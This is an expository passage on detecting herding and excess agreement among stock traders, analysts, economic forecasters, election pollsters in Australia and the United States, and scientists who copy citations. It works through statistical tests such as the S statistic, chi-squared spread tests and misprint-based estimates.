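The model also assumes that traders weigh the evidence in other people's orders perfectly. If real traders were as reluctant to go against their own signals as Weizsäcker's participants, many of the traders the model counts as herding would have followed their own signals instead, and the true shares would be lower than 2% and 4%.

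A statistical comparison strongly favoured the model over an older one in which informed traders are never wrong and therefore never herd. This is good evidence that some private signals are wrong, but weaker evidence of herding, because the older model would also fit badly if traders had imperfect signals and always followed them. The order of the trades is more relevant to herding. On days of good news, purchases made up 48% of decisions in periods of herd-buying, compared with 43% overall. Cipriani and Guarino also tried versions of the model in which uninformed traders bought or sold in runs for reasons of their own, and the estimated amount of herding did not fall.

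They estimate that herding moved the price away from where it would otherwise have been by an average of 4% of the stock's expected value. This seems large for a stock whose daily price changes had a standard deviation of 1%. The size of the news cancels out of the equations they fitted, so the trades cannot be used to estimate how far a given event moved the stock's value. The price estimate therefore deserves less confidence than the estimated shares of traders who herded.

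### Comparing analysts' forecasts with earnings

Stockbrokers employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings, which the companies later announce. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, used the errors in these forecasts to test whether analysts bias their forecasts towards one another's.

Suppose the consensus forecast is $1.00 a share, and one analyst's evidence points to $1.10. If she reports $1.10, her forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low. If she reports $1.05 to stay closer to the others, it will be too high less than half the time. If she reports $1.15 to exaggerate her difference from them, it will be too high more than half the time.

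The test measures the share of forecasts above the consensus that were too high and the share of those below it that were too low. The statistic, *S*, is the average of the two shares. Honest forecasts give a value of one half. A lower value means that forecasts are too close to the consensus, which is herding, and a higher value means that analysts exaggerate their differences, which economists call anti-herding. With 100 forecasts on each side of the consensus, *S* has a standard error of about 0.035, so a value of 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

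Averaging the two shares keeps common evidence from distorting the test. Suppose an unexpected recession cuts earnings across an industry. Perhaps 70% of the forecasts above the consensus will prove too high and only about 30% of those below it too low, so *S* is still one half. *S* also stays at one half if every analyst has relied on the same misleading report. Their agreement would count as herding under *H*, but *S* falls only if analysts make forecasts closer to the consensus than their evidence supports.

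Bernhardt and his co-authors found no support for the herding that critics of experts usually allege. Analysts instead tended to overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

The test needs the realised earnings, so nobody can apply it to a forecast that is still open. It does avoid the mistake Janis's readers made of treating one failure as proof of copying, because it uses the direction of many errors. An observer could calculate *S* for a forecaster's past predictions and use it as a guide to her current ones. This would only help if the forecaster had the same reasons to agree or disagree with her colleagues in both cases, and someone who exaggerates next quarter's earnings to attract clients may behave differently on a question that will stay open for decades.

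*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests for herding among analysts without waiting for earnings. It uses a prediction from game theory that as the number of forecasters grows, their forecasts become less spread out if they want to be close to one another and more spread out if they want to stand apart. The number of analysts who cover a company may depend on how predictable its earnings are, so the study used mergers between brokerages, which change the number for other reasons. It found strong evidence of an incentive to herd.

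In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Jegadeesh and Kim studied how share prices react to analysts' recommendations to buy or sell. Prices reacted more strongly when a new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer. They take this as a sign that investors know about herding and give more weight to analysts who resist it. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a recommendation that departs from the consensus may just contain more news.

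These findings conflict only in part with those of Bernhardt and his co-authors. Recommendations differ from earnings forecasts, and other incentives can outweigh an incentive to herd. Analysts may also herd only at some times, which an average over all analysts can hide. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) found strong herding in earnings forecasts after analysts changed employers, possibly because the workplace was unfamiliar.

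### Forecasters who only seem to herd

Economists have applied similar tests to forecasts of inflation, growth, exchange rates and oil prices. *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) lists 20 such studies, and all but one found herding or exaggeration. Clements suspected that the tests were detecting something else.

To check, he worked out what several tests would find among forecasters who never look at one another's forecasts. He assumed that some of the differences between their forecasts are noise, his term for differences that do not make a forecast more accurate. Even careful forecasters can produce noise, because they may use different statistical models, hold different views about long-run growth, or worry more about guessing too low than too high.

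Harmless noise in a forecaster's model can look like exaggeration in one test and herding in another. Suppose the evidence supports a growth forecast of 2%, but a quirk in one forecaster's model leads her to say 2.5%. Growth will probably be lower than 2.5%, so her forecast will tend to be too high, which is also the direction in which she departed from the consensus. A test like that of Bernhardt and his co-authors will count this as exaggeration. If the quirk disappears by the next quarter, she will revise her forecast down towards 2%, and a test that looks for revisions towards the consensus will count this as herding.

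Clements found this pattern in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, with about 150 people at each forecasting horizon. About 60% of inflation forecasters counted as herding on the test based on revisions. About half counted as exaggerating on the test based on errors, and *S* was above one half for more than 80%. A third method includes a check that noise does not affect, and relatively few forecasters tested positive on it. He concluded that the data do not support herding.

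Slow learning can also look like copying. Some economic models assume that forecasters update only now and then. A forecaster who last studied the economy in January may find in April that growth has weakened. When she lowers her forecast, she moves towards colleagues who noticed the change earlier, even if she has never read their work. A consensus that reflects news she has missed will predict her next revision, which will then wrongly appear as imitation in tests for herding.

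An observer who sees a forecaster move towards the consensus therefore needs to know what new evidence the forecaster received between forecasts. The best case is when the only new information is other people's forecasts. Experimenters can arrange this by asking a participant for an estimate, showing them what others have said, and immediately asking again.

Clements's result also affects how strongly *S* counts as evidence. Noise raises *S*, so a value above one half need not mean that anyone exaggerated, and noise may even hide some herding. It is harder to attribute a value below one half to noise. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied the test to forecasts of housing starts and found exaggeration. In Canada and the United States, more exaggeration went with lower accuracy. They think forecasters may scatter their forecasts on purpose, but noise could also produce this pattern, since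 it would make forecasts less accurate and raise *S*.

Clements's argument is less damaging to the original finding about stock analysts. He doubts that forecasters of the whole economy have much useful information that others lack, but an analyst who follows a few companies closely may well have some. The more of the analysts' disagreement comes from such information, the less noise there is to distort the test's result.

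### Consulting the same AI forecast

People who ask the same AI system for a forecast share evidence, even if they never speak to one another. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although none of them has herded.

In the earlier comparison, each of 21 people has an independent signal that is right two times in three, and the majority is wrong only about 5.6% of the time. If all 21 also see the same AI forecast, which is right four times in five, anyone whose own signal conflicts with it should follow the AI, because odds of 4 to 1 outweigh odds of 2 to 1. Each person's chance of being right rises from 67% to 80%, but all 21 now give the same answer, so the group's chance of being wrong rises from 5.6% to 20%. When the AI is wrong, about 14 of them have private evidence against it that nobody else will see.

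People do not always defer so completely. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park, Karger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. Those with a capable model were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical forecasts. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the capable model made people's forecasts so alike that the crowd as a whole became less accurate. But six questions are few for such a test, and participants who discuss a question with a model in their own words may get different advice.

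Anyone collecting expert opinions can separate the experts' own evidence from an AI system's contribution, without waiting for the outcome, by asking for estimates before and after the experts consult the system and recording which system they used. This method is less reliable if the experts have used the same system for months, because the system may already have shaped their first estimates. The system's answers may also derive from the same experts' published opinions, in which case the experts would be copying one another through it, perhaps without knowing it.

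## Election polls in Australia and the United States: agreement closer than chance allows

An observer can tell that a group agrees too closely only by knowing how closely independent members would agree. Sampling theory gives that figure for election polls, but nobody has an equivalent for expert opinions. If a pollster interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters and about half support a party, chance will typically move the result 1.6 percentage points up or down. Honest pollsters who interview different voters in the same week should therefore publish somewhat different results. If they don't, something besides the voters' answers has made the polls alike.

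Pollsters also have a motive to publish similar results. Kevin Bonham (2019), in *The Miracle Is Over*, recalls that the Australian company Roy Morgan gave Labor 54.5% before the 2001 election, which Labor lost, and that the company lost its contract with a magazine because of the mistake. A pollster runs less of this risk when others make the same mistake, which is the reputational reason for herding described earlier. Pollsters also have the means to herd, because after the interviews they still choose which groups to count more heavily and how to treat undecided voters.

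### Sixteen polls between 51% and 52%

Australian voters rank the candidates on their ballot papers. The two-party-preferred vote assigns each vote for a smaller party to either Labor or the conservative Coalition, whichever the voter ranked higher, so the two sides' shares add to 100%. Pollsters publish an estimate of this vote as their headline figure.

The last 16 polls before the Australian election of 18 May 2019 all gave Labor between 51% and 52%. The Coalition won with 51.5% (Muller 2020, *The 2019 federal election*), leaving Labor with 48.5%.

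The statistical blogger Mark the Ballot tested whether 16 independent random samples could have agreed so closely. The test starts from the average of the polls, which was 51.375% for Labor. It takes the gap between each poll and this average, divides the gap by the standard deviation that sampling theory predicts for a poll of that size, squares the result and adds up all 16:

χ² = Σ ((*xᵢ* − *x̄*) / *σᵢ*)², where *σᵢ* = √(*xᵢ*(100 − *xᵢ*) / *nᵢ*)

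The smallest poll had 707 respondents and put Labor on 51%. That result was 0.375 points from the average and the poll's standard deviation was 1.88 points, so it adds only 0.04 to the total. The largest poll, with 3,008 respondents and Labor on 51.5%, adds 0.02. The nine polls at 51% contribute 0.67, the two at 51.5% contribute 0.03 and the five at 52% contribute 0.98.

The total is 1.68. Sixteen independent random samples would give about 15 on average, one less than the number of polls because the polls' average is calculated from the same polls. They would give a total this low only about once in 108,000 elections.

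The blogger had to assume a sample size of 1,000 for two of the polls, and the test does not account for pollsters rounding their figures. A second calculation, which does, put the chance that all 16 would fall in such a narrow band at about 1 in 50,000. Both calculations imply that the polls were not independent random samples.

This test is outcome-blind because it compares the polls with their own average, not with the election result. It can detect too little spread but not an error that all the polls share. If all the pollsters had reached too many Labor voters, every poll and the average would have moved up together, and the total would have stayed the same.

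### What people said before the vote

Some people had called the polls suspicious before the election. On 13 May, five days before the vote, Mark the Ballot (2019) gave three possible reasons why the results varied so little. The pollsters might be questioning the same online group each time, interviewing about ten times as many people as they reported, or copying one another.

Bonham (2019), in *Poll Roundup and Seat Betting Watch*, took up the warning before the election under the heading "Herding, Herding, Herding". He listed the last 11 polls, six of which had Labor on 51% and five on 52%. If the samples averaged 1,400 people, running the test on these figures gives a total of about 1.5, compared with about 10 expected from independent samples. The chance of independent samples showing so little spread is roughly 1 in 900. On the eve of the vote, The Conversation's *Final poll wrap* also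 described herding as "a big concern".

None of these warnings forecast that Labor would lose. Mark the Ballot's best estimate was still a Labor win with 51.7%. Three days after the election, Bonham wrote that past results had suggested perhaps a 25% chance of a Coalition victory. He admitted that he had warned about the polls without much conviction because earlier fears had come to nothing. Too little spread among polls is a reason to trust their average less, but it doesn't show which way the average is wrong.

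The most direct evidence of herding came out only after the vote. A forum post at the Statistical Society of Australia quotes a *Sydney Morning Herald* report from June 2019 in which Chris Lonergan, who ran a research company, admitted scrapping a poll that showed Labor doing much worse than in other polls. He said he had been "embarrassed" that it differed so much from his competitors' results.

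This is suppressed dissent, and it would create excess agreement even if every published poll were honest. But Lonergan's account, like Schlesinger's explanation of his silence, came only after the outcome was known. Murray Goot notes in *The polls* that Lonergan never disclosed his figures, so nobody can check how different his poll was from the published ones.

One missing poll would not explain why all 16 published polls fell in the band. By Mark the Ballot's second calculation, a typical poll had about an even chance of falling there, so pollsters would have had to carry out about 31 polls and hide the 15 that fell outside it. Newspapers that pay for regular polls would have noticed the gaps.

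### Why the polls were wrong, and why they agreed

The main conclusion of a joint inquiry by the polling industry and the Statistical Society was that the samples did not represent the electorate and that the polls had erred in the same direction by similar amounts (Research Live, *‘Unrepresentative’ samples led to Australian polling ‘failure', finds inquiry*, 2020). One likely reason is that pollsters reached too many educated and politically engaged people. Goot, citing the inquiry, says that pollsters in 2019 did not adjust for education.

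Unrepresentative samples explain why the average was wrong, but not why the individual polls were so close to it. Pollsters who all reach too many graduates will all overstate Labor, but their results will still differ slightly because each interviews different graduates. Inside Story describes a study that attributed the result to late decisions by undecided voters and supporters of smaller parties, who moved to the Coalition. Bonham doubted this because people who voted early had swung to the Coalition more than those who voted on the day. Even if the study was right, late decisions would not have made polls taken weeks apart agree.

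Copying alone is also an incomplete explanation. If all 16 polls had followed one honestly reported poll of 1,400 representative voters, their shared error would have had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The actual error was 2.9 points, and an error that large would happen only about 3% of the time. If the polls had been independent and representative, their combined sample of more than 22,000 would have made such an error practically impossible. The samples were therefore probably biased, whether or not anyone copied.

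Polls can also vary less than chance predicts without pollsters copying competitors. A pollster who keeps returning to the same online panel will get similar answers each time. After the election, Bonham also raised the possibility that companies had smoothed their own results from one poll to the next without saying so. At one stage after the company Galaxy took over Newspoll, the best-known Australian poll, it had published the same two-party figure six times in a row. In constituencies that Galaxy polled twice, the two results differed by little more than a point on average, about half the difference that chance should produce.

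Smoothing matters here because only four companies carried out the polls. If each company had smoothed its series so heavily that it amounted to one reading, there would be four independent figures instead of 16. Four readings, each with an even chance of falling in the band, would all do so one time in 16, which is unremarkable. The figure of 1 in 108,000 therefore rules out 16 independent samples but does not show that the four companies watched one another.

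Only the polling companies' own records could show whether they had herded, and these were hard to get. In *How can Australia reduce the risk of another systemic polling failure*, published in The Conversation, the inquiry's chair describes trying to obtain the pollsters' original data and piecing together the sparse information they had made public. The political scientist Simon Jackman told Crikey that herding is almost impossible to verify unless the pollsters reveal it.

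### The same bunching with different results

Australian polls bunched in 2016 but were still accurate, so bunching does not prove that a failure is coming. Armarium Interreta's *Examining potential causes of the 2019 Australian federal polling error* (2021) finds too little spread in both 2016 and 2019, but a systematic error only in 2019. The final Newspoll in 2016 gave the Coalition 50.5%, and it received 50.4%. *Double Disillusion*, a book on that election, quotes a journalist who judged that the major pollsters had come within about a point of the result.

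Ten companies published final polls in 2025, and all of them put Labor between 51% and 53%. Labor won with 55.2%. Bonham's *2025 Federal Election Pollster Performance Review* (2025) reports an average miss of 2.89 points, almost the same as the 2.93 points of 2019. The polls drew less scrutiny in 2025 because they had the right winner, which is an example of outcome bias. After the 2019 election Bonham gave 11 interviews in a day, eight of them entirely about the polls. In 2025 he thinks he gave one in which the polling was even part of the initial focus, and Goot says that nobody called for an inquiry.

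Mark the Ballot (2025) warned on election day that the polls were again too close together, though much less so than in 2019, and that a polling failure was more likely than usual. The blogger did not know why, but suggested herding or some quirk in how companies reused their panels.

The polls in 2025 had a spread, measured as a standard deviation, of 0.70 points. With the estimates and sample sizes that Goot lists, the test used for 2019 gives a total of 3.8, where independent samples would give about 9. Chance would produce so little spread about one time in 13, so Bonham's description of it as extremely unlikely to have arisen by chance seems too strong.

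Bonham converted every poll's first preferences, which show how many voters put each party first, into a two-party figure using the same rule, based on how preferences flowed at the 2022 election. The spread rose from 0.70 to 1.01 points, close to the 1.16 expected from random sampling for polls of these sizes. The voters' answers therefore varied about as much as expected, and the extra agreement came from how companies converted those answers into their headline two-party figures.

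Nearly all of this difference comes from two companies. Roy Morgan's headline had Labor on 53%, using the preferences its respondents stated, but further down its press release it gave 54% using the 2022 flows. YouGov published 52.2%, and Bonham calculates that the 2022 flows would have given it about 54.3%. In both cases the company's choice moved it towards the others and away from the eventual result. A herding company would have done the same, but Roy Morgan had used the same kind of headline for the previous seven weeks, so it had not changed its method at the last minute to fit in. Anyone could have made this comparison before the vote, and it shows where in the process the agreement appeared.

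### One method, one error

The conversion of preferences explains some of the agreement among the 2025 polls but very little of their error, which came mostly from underestimating Labor's first-preference vote and overestimating the Coalition's. One possible cause is a shared weighting method. Seven of the eight companies whose weighting variables Goot could establish adjusted their samples to match how people had voted in 2022. If a sample contained too many people who had voted Labor that year, the company counted each of them a little less.

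Weighting by past vote works well if the company recorded each respondent's vote at the time. It is riskier if the company asks years later, because some people who have changed sides will misremember how they voted. Suppose that of 1,000 voters, 500 voted Labor last time and 500 voted for the Coalition. Fifty Coalition voters have since moved to Labor, so Labor now has 55%. But half of these 50 say they voted Labor last time as well. The company therefore counts 525 past Labor voters and 475 past Coalition voters, concludes that its sample has too many Labor voters, and weights the groups back to 500 each. This lowers its estimate for Labor to 52.6%, so the poll misses nearly half the swing.

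The ten polls of 2025 averaged 52.3% for Labor, almost the same as its 52.1% at the previous election. This error would produce that pattern if most companies made it. Bonham mentions the risk but stresses that there is no firm evidence of what went wrong. RedBridge/Accent, the only one of the eight companies that did not weight by past vote, had the best final poll on his measures. But that poll still put Labor 2.2 points too low, so past-vote weighting cannot be the whole explanation. Its better result may also have been luck, since it was a single poll of about 1,000 people.

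Goot thinks it more likely that pollsters shared an assumption with politicians and journalists that Labor would win narrowly, if at all, because voters were unhappy about the cost of living. Bonham similarly suggests that the true result may have been "unthinkable" to some pollsters, who had seen polls overestimate Labor's vote at the two previous elections. Goot also reports that the research director of Ipsos, whose poll was furthest from the result, said the company had "overcorrected" after leaning too far the other way in earlier elections.

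A pollster can adjust a surprising result because it looks implausible without copying another poll. She is using common evidence, perhaps badly, if her expectation comes from past elections, but she is herding if it comes from what everyone around her believes about the current election, even if she never looks at a competitor's figures. Comparing published polls cannot distinguish these two cases.

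### The dispute over American swing states

In the United States, the argument about herding began before the result of the November 2024 presidential election was known. The poll analyst Nate Silver accused pollsters of herding, pointing out that about 80% of the polls in the seven swing states likely to decide the election had Kamala Harris and Donald Trump within 2.5 points of each other. Prospect's *US election 2024* describes the stir this caused.

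Americans usually report the gap between the candidates. In a two-way race, the gap varies twice as much as either candidate's share, because a point gained by one is a point lost by the other. If the race were tied, random samples of 800 people would produce gaps with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so only about half would fall within 2.5 points of a tie. If 80% of a large number of polls fell in that range, they would agree far more closely than random sampling allows.

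The economist Justin Wolfers replied that the polls were not that kind of sample. Many pollsters weighted their results by how respondents said they had voted in 2020, and he calculated that this weighting can more than halve the sampling error.

Most of the random error in an ordinary poll comes from how many habitual Democrats and Republicans happen to answer. Weighting by past vote removes that error by fixing the size of each group, which leaves only the error in how many people within each group have changed their minds. If half the electorate voted for each side last time and 95% of each group stays loyal, the variance of a candidate's share falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, each divided by the sample size. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, falls by 56%. For a sample of 800, the standard deviation of the gap between the candidates drops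 from 3.5 points to 1.5, and about 90% of such polls would fall within 2.5 points of a tie.

Real polls would gain somewhat less, because some people did not vote in 2020 and so have no past vote to use. If these people make up 15% of the sample and split evenly between the candidates, the standard deviation is about 2.0 points and about 80% of polls fall within the band. This share matches Silver's figure only because of the numbers chosen here. If one candidate were really a point ahead, it would be about 74%. The calculation shows that honest polls could have agreed as closely as the ones Silver criticised, but not that all of those polls were honest.

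Silver and Wolfers agreed that the polls were closer together than simple random samples would be, but they used different benchmarks for how much honest polls should vary. Sampling theory gives a definite benchmark only when an observer knows the pollsters' methods. Wolfers's explanation was that pollsters weighted by past vote, which an observer could have tested during the campaign by comparing polls that did this with polls that did not. If he was right, the polls that did not weight this way should have been much more spread out.

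Wang (2024), in *Herding, or judgment?*, also warned on election day that people can mistake reweighting for herding, and that it is hard to tell copying from a pollster's expert judgment. Pollsters have to use some judgment to decide who is likely to vote. The difficulty comes when they decide after seeing what result each option would give.

### The AAPOR task force

*An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, October 2025) has the most thorough tests for herding in any of these elections. The task force behind the report, set up by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), first measured how far polls in each swing state differed from the state's average during the last two weeks of the campaign. The typical standard deviation was 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016.

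In a close race, simple random samples of 800 to 900 people would give a spread like that of 2016 or 2020. Sampling alone would reduce the spread to 2.3 points only if each poll had almost 1,900 people, so the drop was real and needed an explanation.

For the next test, the task force compared each poll with two averages of other companies' polls, one from the seven days before its release and one from the seven days after. A pollster can copy only results that are already out, so a herding company's polls should be closer to the earlier average. The task force found no significant difference overall. Only one company's polls were significantly closer to the earlier average, and with many companies in the comparison, this could easily be chance.

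The idea is good because it uses the order in which polls are published, which the chi-squared test does not. But it only works well if the average moves. Suppose a pollster's data show Harris ahead by six points while the average shows a tie, and the pollster publishes a lead of two. If the average still shows a tie the following week, the published poll is two points from both averages, so the test doesn't detect that the pollster cut the lead by two thirds.

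Even a company that always herds would be hard to detect. Suppose its raw results vary by 3.5 points around a constant true gap, and it moves each one halfway towards the average of the ten most recent polls, which have a spread of 2.3 points. If the next ten polls are independent of it, its published results will on average be about 1.4 points from the earlier average and 1.5 from the later one. That is a difference of only a tenth of a point, while for any single poll the two distances can easily differ by a whole point. With ten polls, the company's herding would almost certainly go undetected. If the later polls herd as well, the two averages will be even closer together, which makes the difference smaller.

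A sudden shift in opinion would make a better test, since honest pollsters would detect it at once and herding ones would lag. The 2024 race offered few opportunities for this test. Pasek and colleagues note that the polls moved only slightly even after events such as President Biden's withdrawal. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against herding in the final weeks, when the averages were nearly flat.

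The task force's third test is more informative. Polling companies gave the task force the individual answers behind 59 samples, and it applied its own weights to them. A company could therefore have influenced the new results only through its choice of respondents, whatever it had done to its headline figure. In the samples that recorded a 2020 vote, the errors had a standard deviation of 7.5 points before weighting, 5.2 points after the task force weighted by demographics, and 4.8 points with the companies' own weights. In a slightly smaller set, weighting by both demographics and 2020 vote reduced the standard deviation to 4.1 points. These figures are larger than 2.3 because they cover many kinds of contest.

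The companies' published figures were no closer together than figures from a mechanical procedure that ignored other polls. One would expect them to be closer if the companies had been forcing their results together, so this supports Wolfers's explanation that a shared method produces the agreement. However, the companies chose whether to hand over their data, and the task force warns that the samples are not representative. A company that had adjusted its figures to match its competitors would have had good reason to refuse.

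Estimates for individual groups of voters varied far more than the headline figures. Some polls had Harris 25 points ahead among Hispanic voters and others had her behind. Small samples and different ways of asking questions explain some of this variation. Past-vote weighting would not remove it, because that method fixes the overall balance between the parties but not the balance within each group. A pollster who herded would not remove it either, since she would worry mainly about the headline figure. The variation therefore fits both explanations, as it did with first preferences in Australia.

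More than half of the task force's 16 members worked for organisations that conduct or commission polls, including CNN, the *New York Times* and several research companies. They knew the methods well, but they were judging their own industry and had an interest in clearing it of herding. The task force promised to publish its poll-level data and code so that outsiders can repeat the spread and before-and-after tests. The individual answers, which are its best evidence, remain confidential and are therefore the hardest for outsiders to check.

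The polls' agreement would not be reassuring even if no pollster had copied another. In the final two weeks of the 2024 campaign, polls for all offices overstated the Democrats' margin by an average of 2.7 points, after overstating it by 3.1 points in 2016 and 4.6 in 2020. For most of the 2024 polls, pollsters assumed an electorate much like that of 2020. But turnout rose in counties that had supported Trump and fell in counties that had supported Biden, and pollsters undercounted new voters, many of whom leaned Republican. Averaging more polls with the same assumption could not have corrected the resulting error.

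The shared method still seems to have helped on balance. When the task force added the 2020 vote to its demographic weights, the average overstatement of the Democrats fell from about five points to 3.4. The published 2024 polls were also more accurate than those in the two previous presidential elections. Polls agreed closely both in that election, when errors were smaller, and in Australia in 2019 and 2025, when errors were unusually large, so how closely polls agree does not indicate how accurate they are.

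### What observers could check before election day

The checks differ mainly in what data they require and who has it.

| Check | Data needed | Available before the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the spread with sampling error | Published results and sample sizes | Yes, and bloggers did so in 2019 and 2025 |
| Recalculate headlines with one rule for preferences | First-preference figures | Yes |
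| Compare polls that use a method with polls that do not | Each company's weighting variables | Only where companies disclose them |
| Compare each poll with the weeks before and after | Dates and results | Yes, except for polls in the final week |
| Reweight the raw answers | Individual responses | Only if companies hand them over |
| Look for withheld polls | A list of every poll carried out | Only if companies register polls in advance |
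| Measure the shared error | The election result | No |

Every check in the table except the one in the last row can be made without knowing the election result, but several depend on companies' cooperation. According to Prospect, members of the British Polling Council must make their full data tables and weighting policies freely available, while American pollsters have no such obligation and some sell the details or keep them private. Bonham says that only four of the ten companies with final polls in 2025 were listed as members of the Australian Polling Council, the only body that sets minimum disclosure standards in Australia.

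A pollster who discloses her weighting scheme only after the interviews can still try several schemes and publish the one whose result looks most normal. She could rule this out by committing to a scheme before she collects any answers. If she also registered the poll in advance, others could see when a result like Lonergan's went unpublished.

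## Copied citations and repeated errors: tracing a belief through the research literature

Scientists list the papers they rely on, whereas pollsters seldom reveal what led them to a headline figure. An observer can therefore trace a scientific claim through its citations to the experiments behind it, without knowing whether the claim is true.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had described this as likely or established, and it guided research and treatment trials.

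### Building the citation network

Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for English-language papers on muscle disease that might mention β amyloid or two related molecules. Of the 766 papers he found, 242 addressed the claim. He extracted every statement about the claim and the references cited with it, then classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data on the claim. The resulting network contained 675 citations, 636 of them supportive and 21 critical.

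Greenberg then compared ten papers that reported experiments on patients' muscle. The four that supported the claim all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four gave figures for how many fibres were affected.

The other six papers weakened or refuted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the laboratory that had written the supportive papers, and reported that some of the molecules also appeared in other muscle diseases.

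The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments, and the six critical papers received the other 13 or so. If citations had nothing to do with a paper's findings, the chance that the four supportive papers would be the four most cited would be 1 in 210.

Most of the support passed through review articles, which summarise other people's experiments. Greenberg counted every chain in which one paper cites a second, which may cite a third, and so on. About 95% of these chains passed through four reviews by a single research group, and no review mentioned the critical data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive chains grew 777-fold. Chains can multiply without new evidence. For example, a new review with no data of its own adds 510 chains if it cites ten papers that each have 50 chains behind them.

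### Kinds of distortion

Greenberg names several ways in which citations can give a claim more authority than its evidence supports.

| Distortion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignoring papers that conflict with the claim | Papers on animal and cell models cited the four supportive papers 31 times and the six critical ones once |
| Amplification | Citing papers that have no data on the claim, so that support seems to grow | Authors cited reviews as evidence for experimental results |
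| Citation diversion | Citing a paper but changing its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirmation although it found no β amyloid in three of its five patients and only "few fibres" affected in the other two |
| Citation transmutation | Turning a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | One team suggested that deposits "may represent early changes", and later authors cited this as proof that the deposits come first |
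| Dead end citation | Citing a paper that does not address the point | Nine of the 37 citations for the claim that β amyloid builds up before other damage |
| Back door invention | Presenting brief abstracts as full, peer-reviewed papers | Seven papers did this, with 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

He counts the last four as forms of invention, along with title invention, in which a paper's title states an experimental result that the paper does not report.

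He found the same habits in grant proposals. The US National Institutes of Health released nine that it had funded, and eight contained citation bias or invention.

### Other reasons for leaving out contrary data

Greenberg thought the belief might be an information cascade, but most researchers who repeated the claim had done no experiments of their own, so they had no private signals to ignore. He accepts that many of them may not have known about the contrary data. They relied on reviews that left it out, which is not necessarily herding. But this reliance means that 200 articles in favour of the claim add very little to four papers from one laboratory.

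That laboratory did have contrary evidence in one of its own papers, but its researchers never cited it, although they made 104 citations about β amyloid to other experimental papers. People can forget results that don't fit their views, so the omission may not have been deliberate. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop gives an example from her own work in a lecture, *The psychology of experimental psychologists*. In talks on children's language problems, she regularly cited three twin studies that had found a strong genetic component. For a year or two she failed to mention a fourth with very different findings, even though she knew it well and had collaborated with its authors. She noticed only when she came to write a review. If many researchers forget in this way, citations will become lopsided even if nobody copies anyone else.

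Researchers may also have good reasons to cite some experiments more than others. Greenberg argues that the supportive papers had serious technical weaknesses, so quality is an unlikely explanation here, but a reader needs to understand the experiments to judge that. The same figures for well-founded claims would provide a useful benchmark for how unequally scientists cite good evidence.

### Why shared mistakes point to copying

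When two people make the same correct statement, they may have copied or they may both have looked at the facts. They are much less likely to make the same odd mistake separately.

Suppose authors who look up a paper give its page number correctly 99 times in 100, and otherwise give one of 50 wrong numbers, each equally likely. If two authors both give the right number, an observer learns almost nothing about whether one copied the other, because this would happen about as often with or without copying. But if the first author gives a particular wrong number, a second author who works from the original will give the same one only once in 5,000 cases, while one who copies the first author's entry will repeat it nearly every time. The shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by almost 5,000. An observer who had put the chance of copying at 1% should now put it at about 98%.

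A shared wrong number suggests copying when nothing in the evidence would lead people to that number. A failed consensus is usually different, because misleading common evidence can lead many people to the same mistake separately. The observer therefore needs to ask how likely people were to make the mistake independently.

### Counting misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), in *Read before you cite!*, used repeated misprints to estimate how many authors consult the papers they cite. They studied about 4,300 citations to a 1973 physics paper by Michael Kosterlitz and David Thouless and found that 196 contained a misprint in details such as the page number. There were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times.

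At least 151 of the 196 authors had therefore repeated an earlier mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury gave the other 45 the benefit of the doubt and assumed that they had worked from the original. The share of authors who consulted it, *R*, is then roughly the number of distinct misprints, *D*, divided by the total number of misprints, *T*:

*R* ≈ *D* / *T* = 45 / 196 ≈ 23%

Some of those 45 authors may have made a fresh mistake while copying someone else's entry, so Simkin and Roychowdhury also built a model of how misprints spread. Each new author finds the paper in the reference list of a randomly chosen earlier article. With probability *R* she consults the original, and otherwise she copies the entry. In either case she may introduce a new misprint. With *N* citations in all, the model gives

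*R* = (*D* / *T*) × (*N* − *T*) / (*N* − *D*) ≈ 22%.

This formula assumes that the proportion of misprinted citations is no longer changing. A version that starts from one correct citation and follows the growth from there gives 17%. They concluded that only about 20% of citing authors had read the original, counting as a reader anyone who had at least consulted a trusted source for the reference.

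In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, they later applied the method to twelve papers. The simple ratio ranged from 12% to 58%. Assuming that *R* was the same for all twelve, they estimated it at 18%, with a 95% probability that it was below 34%.

They also considered the objection that one person may have repeated her own mistake. Removing repeated misprints from articles that had an author in common raised the simple estimate for the first paper from 23% to 29%. Other critics pointed out that some misprints are easier to make than others, but a misprint that accounted for one slip in 50 should have appeared about four times among the 196 misprints, not 78.

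The citation database could also have introduced the errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 supposed misprints against the articles themselves and found that 16 of the citations were correct. They treated such database errors as noise. But if the database repeated the same error for several articles, their authors would appear to have copied one another.

### Copying a reference without copying a belief

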